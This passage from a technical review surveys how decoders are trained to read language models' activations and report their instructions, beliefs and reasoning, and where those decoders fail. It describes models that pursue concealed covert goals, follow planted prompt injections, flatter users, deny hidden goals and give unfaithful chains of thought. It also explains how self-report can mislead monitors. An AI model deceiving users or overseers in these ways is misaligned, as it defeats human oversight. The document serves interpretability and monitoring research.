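The baseline comes from asking the same question with an empty system prompt. It accounts for models' default assumptions, such as that the user lives in the United States. If "American" had a probability of 0.70 with the empty prompt, a system prompt about an American user would have to raise it above 0.71 to count.

The filter kept only 78,964 of 399,232 pairs (20%) for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and 26% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then checked the remaining examples again and wrote four questions and answers for each. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, as in LatentQA's masked examples.

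A SynthSys label requires the target's behavior to match the experimenter's assignment. This fixes the main weakness of LatentQA, where nobody checked whether the target itself obeyed. The labels also don't depend on what the target says about itself. If a target denied knowing the user's gender, its wedding advice could still reveal that it knew, and the label would be right.

However, the same filter also removes pairs in which the target has registered the user's gender but its replies don't show it, because the judge will choose "none of the above". The dataset therefore contains no cases in which a belief is present but doesn't show in the target's behaviour. The excluded pairs probably also include many in which the target simply ignored the system prompt, and the filter cannot distinguish the two. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), which reused the data, describes the result of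 the filtering as "(noisily) labeled data" about the target's internal state.

Choi and colleagues tested the decoders on attributes left out of training and on real conversations between chatbots and people who had filled in a survey about themselves. For the smaller Llama model, the decoder gave the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time, more often than a simple classifier trained on the users' true gender. A decoder that reads the model's assumptions should show this pattern, since those assumptions are sometimes false.

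With the larger model, the decoder's accuracy on actual gender was 47%. This is poor for an attribute with two common values, but asking the model directly did far worse, at 26% when it answered freely and 6% when it chose from a list. Choi and colleagues think direct questioning may become less reliable as models become more capable. However, direct questioning often did well on other attributes, and models tend to avoid definite answers about gender.

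Revealed beliefs are hard to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked the Llama models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was. For the real conversations, they found only two requests without a heavy bias, a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and an obituary. Those worked only for gender and only with the smaller model. They also acknowledge that consistent behaviour does not identify the model's "true" internal representation, which may not be well defined.

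Choi and colleagues' steering experiments complicate the argument from steering in LatentQA. They changed activations until the decoder named a different attribute, then checked whether the target behaved accordingly. It did when the decoder read activations from all layers. When the decoder read only layer 15, as Pan and colleagues' does, its answer changed but the target's behaviour largely did not, although this decoder had been about as accurate as the all-layer one at reading activations. A decoder can evidently be accurate by using features that accompany a belief without causing the behaviour.

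A simpler method is to ask the target for its beliefs and train on the answers. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) does this, though it trains a compact, editable vector rather than a decoder that writes text. After each conversation, the target answers multiple-choice questions about the user, and its probabilities for the options become the training signal. These labels are self-report, so they omit whatever the target declines to reveal in its answers. The omission could be large for a sensitive attribute, judging by the 6% that Choi and colleagues obtained from multiple-choice questions about gender.

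### Recovering a whole set of instructions

Real prompts seldom contain only one instruction. A user may want an email to a manager that is polite, mentions a date and keeps a surprise party secret. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to list everything the target was told to do. (The PRISM conversation dataset that Choi and colleagues used is unrelated.) The decoder takes no question. It receives layer-16 activations from the last 128 tokens of the target's reply, but none from the prompt, and writes a bulleted list.

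The labels come from the prompt alone. Qwen3.5-9B, which is also the target model in the main experiments, extracted the instructions from each prompt before the target replied. A person checked 180 of the extracted entries and found 176 correct, three partly correct and one wrong. The entries describe a text that anyone can read, so they are not self-report. However, the model could habitually overlook the same instructions both when extracting them and when replying, and the check would not have revealed this because it covered only extracted entries.

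Training on about 280,000 such examples taught the decoder to produce lists, but it tended to leave out minor constraints and add plausible ones. Gressel and colleagues therefore continued with reinforcement learning, in which the decoder writes several lists and a judge model scores them:

$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \times \text{hallucination rate} - \text{length penalty}$$

Coverage is the share of true instructions that appear in the list, and the hallucination rate is the share of listed entries that nothing supports. If a prompt has five instructions and the decoder lists four of them plus an invented one, the reward is 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.72. The length penalty applies only to lists that are less than half or more than one and a half times as long as the true one. The reward penalizes missed instructions more than invented ones because an auditor can see an invented entry and check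 it, but won't notice an omission.

The 1,000 test prompts included two kinds absent from training. One kind gives the assistant a respectable role, a covert goal and orders to conceal that goal. For instance, an adviser has to push one academic programme by presenting all the alternatives as failure. The other kind contains a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an outsider planted in a document or email that the target processes. The researchers selected prompts on which the target pursued the covert goal or followed the planted instruction.

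| Method | All instructions | Covert goals | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 77% | 84% | 68% |
| Activation oracle (Karvonen and colleagues' method) | 54% | 44% | 46% |
| LatentQA decoder | 44% | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5, reading only the reply | 59% | 56% | 54% |

These figures measure coverage, and the target model for all three decoders was Qwen3.5-9B. About 2% of the entries in PRISM's lists were unsupported. Because the judge that scored the lists had also supplied the training rewards, Gressel and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score them again. GPT-5.5 was stricter, giving PRISM 73.5% coverage and 5.1% unsupported entries, but the ranking of the decoders it rescored stayed the same.

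The covert goals are conflict cases because the model presents itself as a neutral adviser in its reply, while the prompt gives it a different goal. PRISM recovered most of these goals without having trained on any, which counts against the worry that a decoder trained without conflict cases must pick up only self-presentation. The older decoders did worse than a strong model that saw only the reply, so access to activations does not guarantee an advantage over careful reading.

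The covert goal, like the personas, was written in the prompt. To test how much this mattered, Gressel and colleagues kept each reply fixed and recomputed its activations with attention to the prompt blocked. Coverage of all the instructions in the covert-goal prompts fell from 65% to 33%. On ordinary requests it fell only from 98% to 93%, because the reply usually makes the request obvious. Some of the loss may have occurred because the altered activations were unlike anything in PRISM's training, but much of what the decoder finds in the harder cases apparently comes from the target attending to the instruction text.

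PRISM also recovers instructions that the target refuses. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the target complied with none of 1,500 prompts, yet PRISM listed 62% of the harmful instructions. On a benchmark of deceptive tasks, the target complied with 9 of 300 prompts, and PRISM listed 87% of the instructions. An auditor who reads "deceive the user" in PRISM's output therefore learns that the prompt asked for deception, but has to check separately whether the target is deceiving the user.

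Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this gap, because they ultimately want to monitor the instructions that steer the model. They propose labels that mark each instruction as followed, refused or ignored, and that add subgoals that emerge only in the reply. Someone would have to infer these labels from the target's behaviour, which would bring its self-presentation back into the training data.

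## Labels from the input text: classification and context prediction

Besides system prompts, researchers can run the target model on film reviews, news items or web pages and train a decoder on facts about those texts. Some of the labels come from people who annotated the texts for other purposes. The rest are the words just before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activations. The target writes nothing in either case, so its self-report can't enter the labels. Karvonen and colleagues got about 94% of the training examples for their activation oracles this way.

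### Annotated texts as yes/no questions

Karvonen and colleagues drew 48,000 examples from each of seven public datasets. The datasets cover the truth of simple statements, factual relations, the sentiment of film reviews, the gender of the person a text describes, whether one sentence follows from another, the names a text mentions, and the tense of its verbs.

In one example, the target model is given a fragment of a film review, "contains no wit, only labored gags". The decoder receives activations from near the end of the text and the question "Is this a negative review?", and the label is "Yes". Most of the datasets record only the correct category for each text, so the team substituted a wrong category in half of the examples to create questions with the answer "No". For example, a sentence about protesters in London might be paired with a question about whether it mentions Madrid.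 Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 wordings of each question.

In two thirds of the examples, the decoder receives a single activation, taken one to five tokens before the end of the text. The position varies because decoders that always received an activation from the same position generalised poorly. The team favoured single activations because a decoder that receives the whole sentence's activations can often reconstruct the sentence and classify it.

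The skill carries over to kinds of questions that are not in the training data. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the same method on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. It reports 92.5% accuracy at identifying a text's language, 85.3% at identifying a news topic and 84.1% at telling singular from plural subjects, where guessing would give 50%.

The labels record what is true of the text, which may differ from what the target believes. For example, the training statement "The city of Paris is in Italy" is labelled "No" because Paris is in France. The target presumably agrees, so a decoder could produce this label equally well by reporting whether the target takes the statement to be true, by detecting the marks of a false statement in the text, or by reconstructing the statement and checking it against its own knowledge. An auditor wants the first kind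 of decoder. Training would favour it only on examples where the target's belief differs from the facts and the label follows the belief, such as a "Yes" label for a target trained to believe that Paris is in Italy. In this dataset, the label follows the annotator even when the target is wrong about a fact, so those examples train the decoder away from the target's belief.

The seven datasets contain no questions about the assistant, so they provide no labels for its goals. In Karvonen and colleagues' training mixture, such questions come only from 64,000 LatentQA examples about system prompts.

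### Predicting the neighbouring words

Annotated datasets are limited, but any text can supply labels for context prediction. The target reads a passage, and the decoder receives one activation or several consecutive ones and must produce a given number of tokens that came before or after. For example, if the passage is "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon" and the decoder receives the activation on "noon" and is asked for the previous four tokens, the label is "leaves the harbour at". The decoder can recover those words only if attention has carried information about them into that activation. The requested tokens never overlap with the ones whose activations the decoder receives, so it can't succeed by copying.

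Karvonen and colleagues made 600,000 such examples, half from web pages and half from people's conversations with chatbots. In the main text of their paper, the activation run and the requested text are each 1 to 20 tokens long, but an appendix gives 1 to 50. In Anthropic's summary of the work, they compare the task's role to that of language model pretraining, which also scales to very large amounts of text because it needs no annotation.

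| Training data | Examples | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words of the text |
| Classification | 336,000 | Existing annotations |
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | The instruction, as elaborated by o1-preview |

The full mixture contains about 65 million tokens, and training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on it took ten hours on one processor. Later training mixtures still include context prediction. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, context prediction on web text makes up 37.5% of the decoder's training data, the same share as the questions about users.

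Labels from preceding text relate more closely to the target than labels from following text. The target has already processed the preceding words, so its activations may well hold them, whereas the following words depend on whoever wrote the page. If the page continues "and reaches the island by two" when the target predicted a remark about the weather, the label trains the decoder to predict the page rather than the target's prediction. Bauer and colleagues object to web text for a related reason: predicting how it continues takes knowledge of the earlier text but hardly any of what the target is computing. They prefer text that the target generated.

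The chatbot conversations slightly qualify the claim that these labels are free of self-report, because they presumably include chatbots' statements about themselves. Such labels are true, since they only record that those words occurred, and other models generally wrote the words. But they also train the decoder, to some extent, to produce standard descriptions of AI assistants.

### What the text-based tasks contribute

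Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained model with decoders trained on the system-prompt questions alone, on those plus classification, and on all three kinds of data. Across twelve combinations of a model and a test, including tests on models trained to keep secrets, the full mixture gave the best result in ten and came within the margin of error of the best in the other two. It also made results less sensitive to the learning rate. A decoder trained on system-prompt questions alone named the user's gender correctly 91% of the time at the best learning rate but only 65% at the second best, while the full mixture gave stable results over most of the range.

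Each added dataset also increased the total amount of data. To separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity, the team trained two decoders for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. One used only system-prompt questions and classification. The other also used context prediction, which made up 240,000 of its examples (60%). The second decoder did better on most measures, even though only 160,000 of its examples had a proper question and answer. A third decoder, trained on the full million examples, did better still.

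The team concludes that both the variety and the quantity of data help. The quantity result is clear enough. The variety result may instead reflect that context prediction is a better task than classification, and the comparison can't rule this out because it includes no decoder trained on context prediction alone. Either way, raw text can replace more than half of the annotated data without loss, at least for this model.

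A falling loss on context prediction may not mean that the decoder is getting better at answering questions. Bauer and colleagues found that the loss improves very regularly with more training, but they warn that the decoder may just be learning surface statistics of text that don't help it do that.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Vincent Huang and colleagues built a decoder around context prediction. They put a narrow channel between the target model's activations and the decoder so that people could see what an answer was based on.

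Each training example is a passage of web text cut into three consecutive 16-token segments, the prefix, the middle and the suffix. The target, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, reads the prefix and the middle. The decoder then has to predict the suffix from the target's layer-15 activations on the middle alone, so the prefix can help only through its effect on those activations.

Before an activation reaches the decoder, an encoder reduces it to a few "concepts":

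$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{W}_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation, with 4,096 numbers. The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ turn it into 32,768 scores, one for each concept. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector of 4,096 numbers, $\mathbf{a}'$. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimise

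$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\left(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1},\; \mathbf{a}'_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}'_{16}\right)$$

where $s_1$ to $s_{16}$ are the suffix tokens. This is the ordinary label loss with the suffix as the label. The team also tried training the decoder to match the target's own predictions instead of the actual text, which would tie the labels more closely to the target, but the results were slightly worse.

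The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. A separate automated procedure then describes each concept in words, using the passages in which the concept is most active. Some concepts stopped being used during training, including nearly a third of them in a run of 72 million tokens. To prevent this, the team added a loss term that moved unused concepts towards activations they almost matched. Concept quality levelled off at around 100 million tokens, which suggests that text prediction alone may supply only a limited training signal.

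After this pretraining, the team froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions with SynthSys, the dataset of assumptions about users, with labels confirmed by the target's behaviour. The finished system's training labels therefore don't come from input text alone. It did about as well as a decoder without the narrow channel on age and gender, two attributes left out of the training.

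Huang and colleagues also tested cases in which the target described its own behavior poorly. They asked Llama for a prime number that it couldn't work out, such as the 9,973rd, and put the answer in the user's message as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to answer that it had used some clever mathematical trick. The decoders handled this conflict case well and mostly revealed the hint, although the version with 16 concepts did so only after the longest pretraining. However, they received activations from the message that contained the hint, so they could have succeeded by recovering its text. Their answers show that the hint was present, but the evidence that Llama used it comes from a separate check, in which Llama failed without the hint.

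Another test leaves less room for that explanation. The team gave the target only the message "Hi." and added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans, to its activations. The system named the concept far more often than either the target itself or a decoder trained without the channel. But the vector came from the difference between activations on a paragraph about the concept and activations on an unrelated paragraph, so it probably resembled what the decoder had learned to read from web pages.

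The most interesting disagreement is about why Llama refuses harmful requests. In its refusals, Llama usually cites the user's safety, while the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal or formal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as corroboration because the descriptions came from a different procedure, though they acknowledge that the reason for a refusal is hard to test directly. The corroboration is weak, since the same description also covers full stops.

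A claim about arithmetic had firmer support. Llama often ranks 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and in about 30% of such cases the decoder's output mentioned times and dates. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

### Text inversion

Training a decoder to recover neighbouring words also makes it better at text inversion, which means rebuilding the input text and answering from that copy. This does no harm if an auditor wants to know what the text says, but it is a problem if the auditor takes the answer as evidence of something the target computed or believes, because anyone could have got the same answer by reading the text.

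*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested whether inversion could explain the success of earlier decoders. "Privileged" means obtainable from inside the target model but not from its inputs and outputs. On Li and colleagues' factual test, which has six kinds of question, Llama 3 did as well from the text alone as the trained decoder did from activations. With Mistral's Ministral, the text-only version did better, scoring 68% against 61%.

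They then carried out the inversion explicitly, training one model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its layer 15 activations and having an ordinary copy of Llama 3 answer the questions from the rebuilt text. This method got 64% right, averaged over the six kinds of question, compared with 61% for the trained decoder reading the same layer. When the rebuilding model received only one activation instead of all of them, the best average was about 30%. Using single activations, as Karvonen and colleagues often do, therefore makes inversion harder but doesn't rule it out.

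The experiment shows that inversion would be enough to produce the earlier scores. The decoders may have worked differently, but the scores can't be evidence of anything more than inversion.

Input-text labels keep self-report out of the training data, but they also strengthen inversion, which can let self-report back in during an audit. The decoder often receives activations from the audited model's own reply. If the reply contains "I have no hidden goals", a decoder that rebuilds this sentence and answers from it will agree with the model. That agreement is worthless as evidence, even though no training label came from the model's testimony.

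*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses inversion as its method. A reading model reconstructs the input from the last token's activation without seeing any question, and an answering model receives only the reconstructed text. An auditor can at least read that text and see what the answer is based on, but this design makes it hard to report information the target model holds that was not in its input.

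### PersonaQA

A test that rules out inversion must use facts that the target has learned but the input doesn't contain. Li and colleagues invented people with a name, a country and favourites such as a food, a sport and a board game. They trained a target on fictional biographies and interviews to put these facts in its weights. The decoder, which was not trained on this material, received the target's activations on a text containing a person's name and had to output that person's attributes.

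The dataset has three versions. In the original, people's attributes fit their names, so Ahmed Hassan comes from Egypt and likes the Egyptian dish koshari. The second version shuffles the attributes among the people, so Ahmed Hassan may come from Italy. The third uses made-up names and attributes.

| PersonaQA version | Trained decoder | Same model given only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 33% | 15% |
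| Attributes shuffled | 3.5% | 1% |
| Attributes made up | 0% | 0% |

These are averages over the six attributes, with Llama 3 as the target. Shuffling the facts removes nearly all of the 33%, which would otherwise suggest success. When the decoder read the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the *unshuffled* facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

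Li and colleagues also did the reverse, training the decoder on made-up facts that the target had never learned. A faithful decoder should have found none of these facts in the target, but this one gave the made-up answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so chance explains some of these answers, but probably not the higher rates.

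On a larger version of the dataset, a simple classifier trained directly on the target's activations averaged only about 25%, which makes the decoders' results harder to judge. A language model may be able to answer a question about Ahmed Hassan without representing all his attributes while it processes his name, and a decoder can't recover facts that aren't in the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with decoders trained on their mixture. The original data was not public, so they built their own set, with 500 texts about each of 100 people. They gave the target only "My name is" followed by the name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%.

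The gain to 14% is small, but inversion can't produce it, because the shuffling makes the name useless as a clue. The decoder also wasn't trained on the model that had learned the facts. So labels about input text can teach a decoder to read at least some information that isn't in the input.

It is unclear how much more the decoders could have read from the activations. The fine-tuned targets correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but only about 55% of the yes/no versions, barely better than guessing. For the Llama and Qwen models, the decoders did better than the targets on the yes/no questions. The targets may store the facts in a form they can retrieve only when the question resembles the training data.

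Claude's 35% is weak evidence about the effect of the mixture, because its decoders did about equally well with every training configuration. Their training also differed in that it changed all of the decoder's weights, used activations from a single middle layer, and had the decoder predict only preceding text. The team doesn't know whether these differences or the way Claude stored the facts explain the higher score.

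### Tests outside specially trained models

Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested the publicly released Qwen3 decoders on safety questions about ordinary models, because earlier evaluations had relied largely on models that researchers had trained to have a secret. They published the results in 2026, first as a post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, and then as a conference paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

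The decoders' answers were often too vague to be wrong. A judge model rated 49% of the answers vague or generic when the researchers probed the target's written reasoning on problems from several subjects. More specific answers were often made up. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the decoder correctly mentioned arrangements but then discussed the letters of the word "banana".

Jakkli and colleagues set three tasks in which recovering nearby text wouldn't help:

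- **Predicting a number.** The target received an arithmetic problem, and the decoder had to predict the answer before the target wrote it. It produced the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem was.
- **Detecting flattery.** The target had changed its answer to suit a preference that the user expressed, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The decoder could hardly distinguish this reasoning from reasoning without such influence.
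- **Noticing missing information.** The target worked on puzzles that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact. The decoder received activations from phrases that occurred in both kinds of reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". It gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

The third task is an especially clean control because the words are identical and only the target's state differs. Still, the decoder could fail either because it missed the relevant information or because the activations on those few words didn't hold it. Jakkli and colleagues partly addressed this for flattery by training a simple classifier on the same activations. The classifier did better than the decoder, but they scored it on its own training examples, so the comparison favors the classifier.

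Decoders did somewhat better at explaining why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, and roughly half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a model could answer from the preceding text. The researchers then edited earlier steps so that the target changed course for a different reason. When a decoder correctly changed its answer, it always repeated a keyword from just before the probed words.

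In other settings, identical text has produced different readings. The decoder that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on the original model could often name the hidden word even when the secret-keeping model wrote deliberately uninformative text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three models that each hid a different word and got three different readings, though its decoder was trained by reconstruction. A plausible explanation for the contrast is that fine-tuning changes a model's activations strongly and lastingly, while a passing state such as confusion about a puzzle changes them less.

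### When the decoder answers from its own knowledge

A decoder can also ignore the activations altogether. Jakkli and colleagues examined this with topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Qwen has learned facts about these events but denies them or refuses to discuss them, so these topics are a natural test of cases where a model's output conflicts with its knowledge. An auditor might hope to use the decoder to find out whether the model is hiding something, and what.

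The decoder supplied withheld facts, but it was a trained copy of Qwen and had the same facts in its own weights. As a control, the researchers therefore asked it the same questions without injecting any activations, and its answers were about as good or better. An ordinary copy of Qwen that received the transcript as text also did about as well on most of the prompts. The decoder's answers on these topics were thus no evidence about what the target's activations contained.

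Training the decoder to answer varied questions about hidden information and model behaviour had evidently made it less likely than the target to refuse, even though no label concerned Chinese politics. This slightly eases the worry that a decoder copied from the target will keep the target's evasions. It also shows that a decoder can correctly contradict the target's self-report without having read anything from the target.

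The no-activation control identifies answers that come from the decoder's knowledge and the question alone. A text-only control, in which a model gets the input text but no activations, identifies answers that anyone could infer from the text. An answer counts as a reading of the target's internal state only if neither control can produce it. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that future evaluations include, as standard, the no-activation control and tasks that exclude text inversion.

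### How much of the failure is measurement

Bauer and colleagues, including Nanda and Karvonen, replied that some of the poor scores come from how researchers measured them. Decoders based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes/no questions regardless of the content. Suppose a decoder gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for every flattering reply and 0.1 for every honest one. It answers "No" each time, so it gets 50% right on a balanced test, yet its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly.

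The area under the curve (AUC) measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the flattery task of Bauer and colleagues, the original decoder had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83.

The point about the fixed threshold is sound, but it doesn't explain the earlier result. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had already reported their flattery score as an AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and it was 0.60 when the decoder received the target's whole reply. Differences in the models, the examples or the wording of the question might explain that score, and the earlier test was small, with ten prompts of each kind. The threshold is also irrelevant to open questions, where the decoder has to give a specific answer.

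On open questions, the decoder does better when it receives more activations. The reasons for abandoning a line of reasoning, for example, may be spread over dozens of tokens. The original decoder's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The decoder matched a text-only control at about 20 activations and outperformed it at 50. It also invented details less often as the number of activations grew. Still, 2.10 is a low score, and longer windows give the decoder more text to reconstruct, which makes the text-only comparison more important.

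Some invented answers can also be avoided. Bauer and colleagues asked a decoder for a secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This retained 19% of the cases, and 94% of those answers were correct, compared with 47% of single answers. Agreement filters out random guesses but not consistent ones, so a decoder that answers "12" to every arithmetic problem would pass.

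Early in the project, they also tried a stricter text-only control, in which they trained a model on the decoder's tasks and gave it all the preceding text in place of the activations. It performed about as well as the decoder, though they consider the run too uncertain to count as strong evidence. If the result held on every task, an overseer who already has the transcript would gain nothing by using a decoder to monitor a model. A decoder could still show which activations hold a given piece of information and help audit a model whose secret came from training and appears in no transcript.

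## Labels from the model's own outputs

Labels can also come from text the target generates, which is more closely tied to its activations than a web page is. But that text may describe the target itself, and a label that repeats such a description is only as accurate as the description.

Suppose the target is answering a multiple-choice question. It first writes a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language, and then answers C. A researcher can use its output in three ways:

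- **As behaviour.** The label records what the target went on to produce, such as the answer C or the words "let me check the units".
- **As commentary.** The label repeats an explanation from the chain of thought, such as that the target rejects B because its units are wrong.
- **As testimony.** The researcher asks the target about itself ("Did you guess?") and uses the reply as the label.

A behaviour label records what the target wrote, so it is true even if the text is a lie. Commentary and testimony are both self-report, so those labels are true only if the target describes itself correctly. Commentary has the advantage that the target processes its written reasoning before it answers, so a step in that reasoning can influence the answer, whereas a reply to a later question can't.

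The same words can be behaviour or commentary, depending on the question they are used to answer. If the target writes "B has the wrong units", those words correctly answer "What will the assistant write about B?", but they correctly answer "Why does the assistant reject B?" only if the units were the reason.

Behaviour labels are also partly random, because a language model usually samples each token from a probability distribution. If a target in a given state answers C 60% of the time and B otherwise, the decoder's average loss is $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the decoder gives to C. This loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, so training on many labels that look inconsistent still pushes the decoder towards the target's actual tendencies.

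### Questions about unwritten reasoning

Bauer and colleagues built a question set from the target's chains of thought to replace LatentQA, whose questions don't address the target's reasoning. Their method has four steps:

1. The target, Qwen3-8B, writes a chain of thought. Much of the collection is mathematics.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads it and chooses a point at which to split it into an earlier and a later part.
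3. Sonnet writes a question about the later part, together with the answer.
4. The decoder receives activations from the earlier part and trains on Sonnet's answer.

Sonnet's instructions set two requirements. The question should plausibly be answerable from the activations from the earlier part, which Bauer and colleagues call solvability. It should not be answerable from the text of that part alone, because then the decoder could succeed by text inversion. In their conference abstract, they call this second requirement targetedness.

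For example, suppose the target model is counting the ways to seat six people at a round table and has just written "so there are 720 arrangements". It is about to correct this, because it counted rotations of the same seating separately. "What mistake will the assistant correct?" would be a good question if the activations already contain some sign of the mistake.

Some evidence suggests that activations can encode information before it appears in the text. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews experiments in which hidden states encoded whether a future answer would be correct before the model had written the relevant reasoning. The paper treats results from simple classifiers only as evidence of when the information is present, unless an intervention shows that the model uses it.

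Sonnet is given only text, so it can't check whether a particular question is solvable. Some of its labels may therefore still encourage guessing, as Bauer and colleagues suspect LatentQA's did. The two requirements also conflict to some extent, because the target computed its activations from the same text. If a careful reader can't answer a question, the target may not have resolved it either. Bauer and colleagues recommend inspecting such datasets by hand, since in their experience language models are not very good at writing these questions or judging the answers.

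The dataset's labels can be behaviour, such as "It will recount the seatings", or commentary, such as "It doubts the total because it noticed the rotations", which also contains the target's explanation. The two requirements don't exclude commentary.

### Results on AObench

Bauer and colleagues assembled AObench, a set of eleven tests, to evaluate their changes. In one, the decoder receives activations from identical tokens that followed different text, and its answers should differ accordingly. In another, the decoder predicts which answer the target would give to an exam question if it had to stop reasoning and answer immediately. Other tests cover hidden words, flattery and arithmetic. The team adjusted the overall score for chance, so a decoder that guesses should get about 0.

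| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original recipe of Karvonen and colleagues | 0.244 |
| Original, with the target's own reasoning in place of web text for context prediction | 0.274 |
| Original, with the new questions in place of LatentQA | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

Every decoder trained on 50 million tokens. The team ran each of the two single replacements three times. The full recipe also uses five neighbouring layers and injects the activations more strongly.

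The second row is the cleanest test of behaviour labels, because only the source of the text used for context prediction changes. The gain is small, although Bauer and colleagues had good reasons to expect a larger one. Besides their objection to web text, they note that auditors will mostly apply decoders to text that the target model wrote.

The new questions brought the largest single improvement. But replacing the old ones changed the source of the text, the design of the questions, and the model that wrote them (Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of o1-preview), so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from solvability and targetedness. Bauer and colleagues note that the new questions, which also come from the target's reasoning, may already supply some of what the target's text adds to context prediction (the second row), so the separate gains can't be added up.

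The decoder's specificity score, again adjusted for chance, also rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The decoder at first invented more details, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to it making more specific claims that could turn out wrong. They report that, after allowing for this, the score for avoiding such errors rose steadily from 68.8% to 84.6%. That score averages four tests, including predicting a hidden number and noticing missing information, so it partly measures plain accuracy.

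Bauer and colleagues are cautious about all these figures. The judge models are unreliable on open-ended answers, and several scores change with the wording of the question, although the ranking of the recipes was stable across repeated runs. They also tried rewarding the decoder for specific, well-founded answers, but could not get a judge model to reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

In their full paper, Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as "marginal" and the improvement in ease of use as "substantial". In the abstract on the conference's website, they call the gains on hallucination and vagueness "modest but significant". The two versions differ more on reading several layers at once. The abstract calls this a preliminary negative result because it lowered the training loss without much benefit on the tests, while the full paper reports a gain of about 0.05 on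 AObench. The benefit of reading several layers is therefore less certain than the benefit of the new questions, which the abstract doesn't contradict.

Labels that record only behaviour also exist for harder questions about reasoning. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks with objective answers in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026). Most involve predicting what a model will do, detecting the effect of an intervention, or identifying how its outputs are distributed over repeated runs. When Bauer and colleagues trained decoders on these tasks, the decoders matched simple classifiers but never clearly beat them. Behaviour labels can evidently teach a decoder to make specific predictions without making it better at open questions.

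### A chain of thought that omits the deciding hint

A target might answer B to a multiple-choice question about which of four liquids will sink in water, then switch to C when the researcher asks again and adds, "I think the answer is C, but I'm not sure." Its chain of thought discusses the density of liquid C but never mentions the suggestion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such cases as a shortcut, in which information passes from the prompt to the answer without going through the written reasoning.

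| Label source | Question | Label | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which option will the assistant choose? | C | Yes |
| Commentary | Why will it choose C? | Because C is denser than water | Not as the deciding reason |
| Testimony | Did the user's suggestion change its answer? | No (its reply when asked) | No |
| Comparison of the two runs | Did the user's suggestion change its answer? | Yes | Yes |

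The decoder receives activations from the early part of the reasoning, which may contain traces of both the suggestion and the argument about density that the target is about to write. Training on the commentary label penalizes the decoder for attributing the choice to the suggestion and rewards it for giving density as the reason. After many such examples, the decoder learns to predict the target's justification and present it as the cause. An auditor who asks the decoder why the target chose C will get the justification that the target would have given anyway, and the target's activations will appear to confirm it.

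A more honest target reduces this effect but doesn't reverse it, because commentary labels, like testimony labels, penalise a decoder for reporting what the target left out. Suppose a suggestion decided 1,000 answers and the target mentioned it in 990 of them. The labels would still count 10 errors for a decoder that always reports the real cause, and none for one that repeats the target's account.

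A better annotator might not help. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, which appears to be the conference version of Ivanova and colleagues' work, tested human reviewers and leading language models on reasoning that omits or misrepresents what drove the behaviour. Both often did no better than chance, even with optimised prompts for the models.

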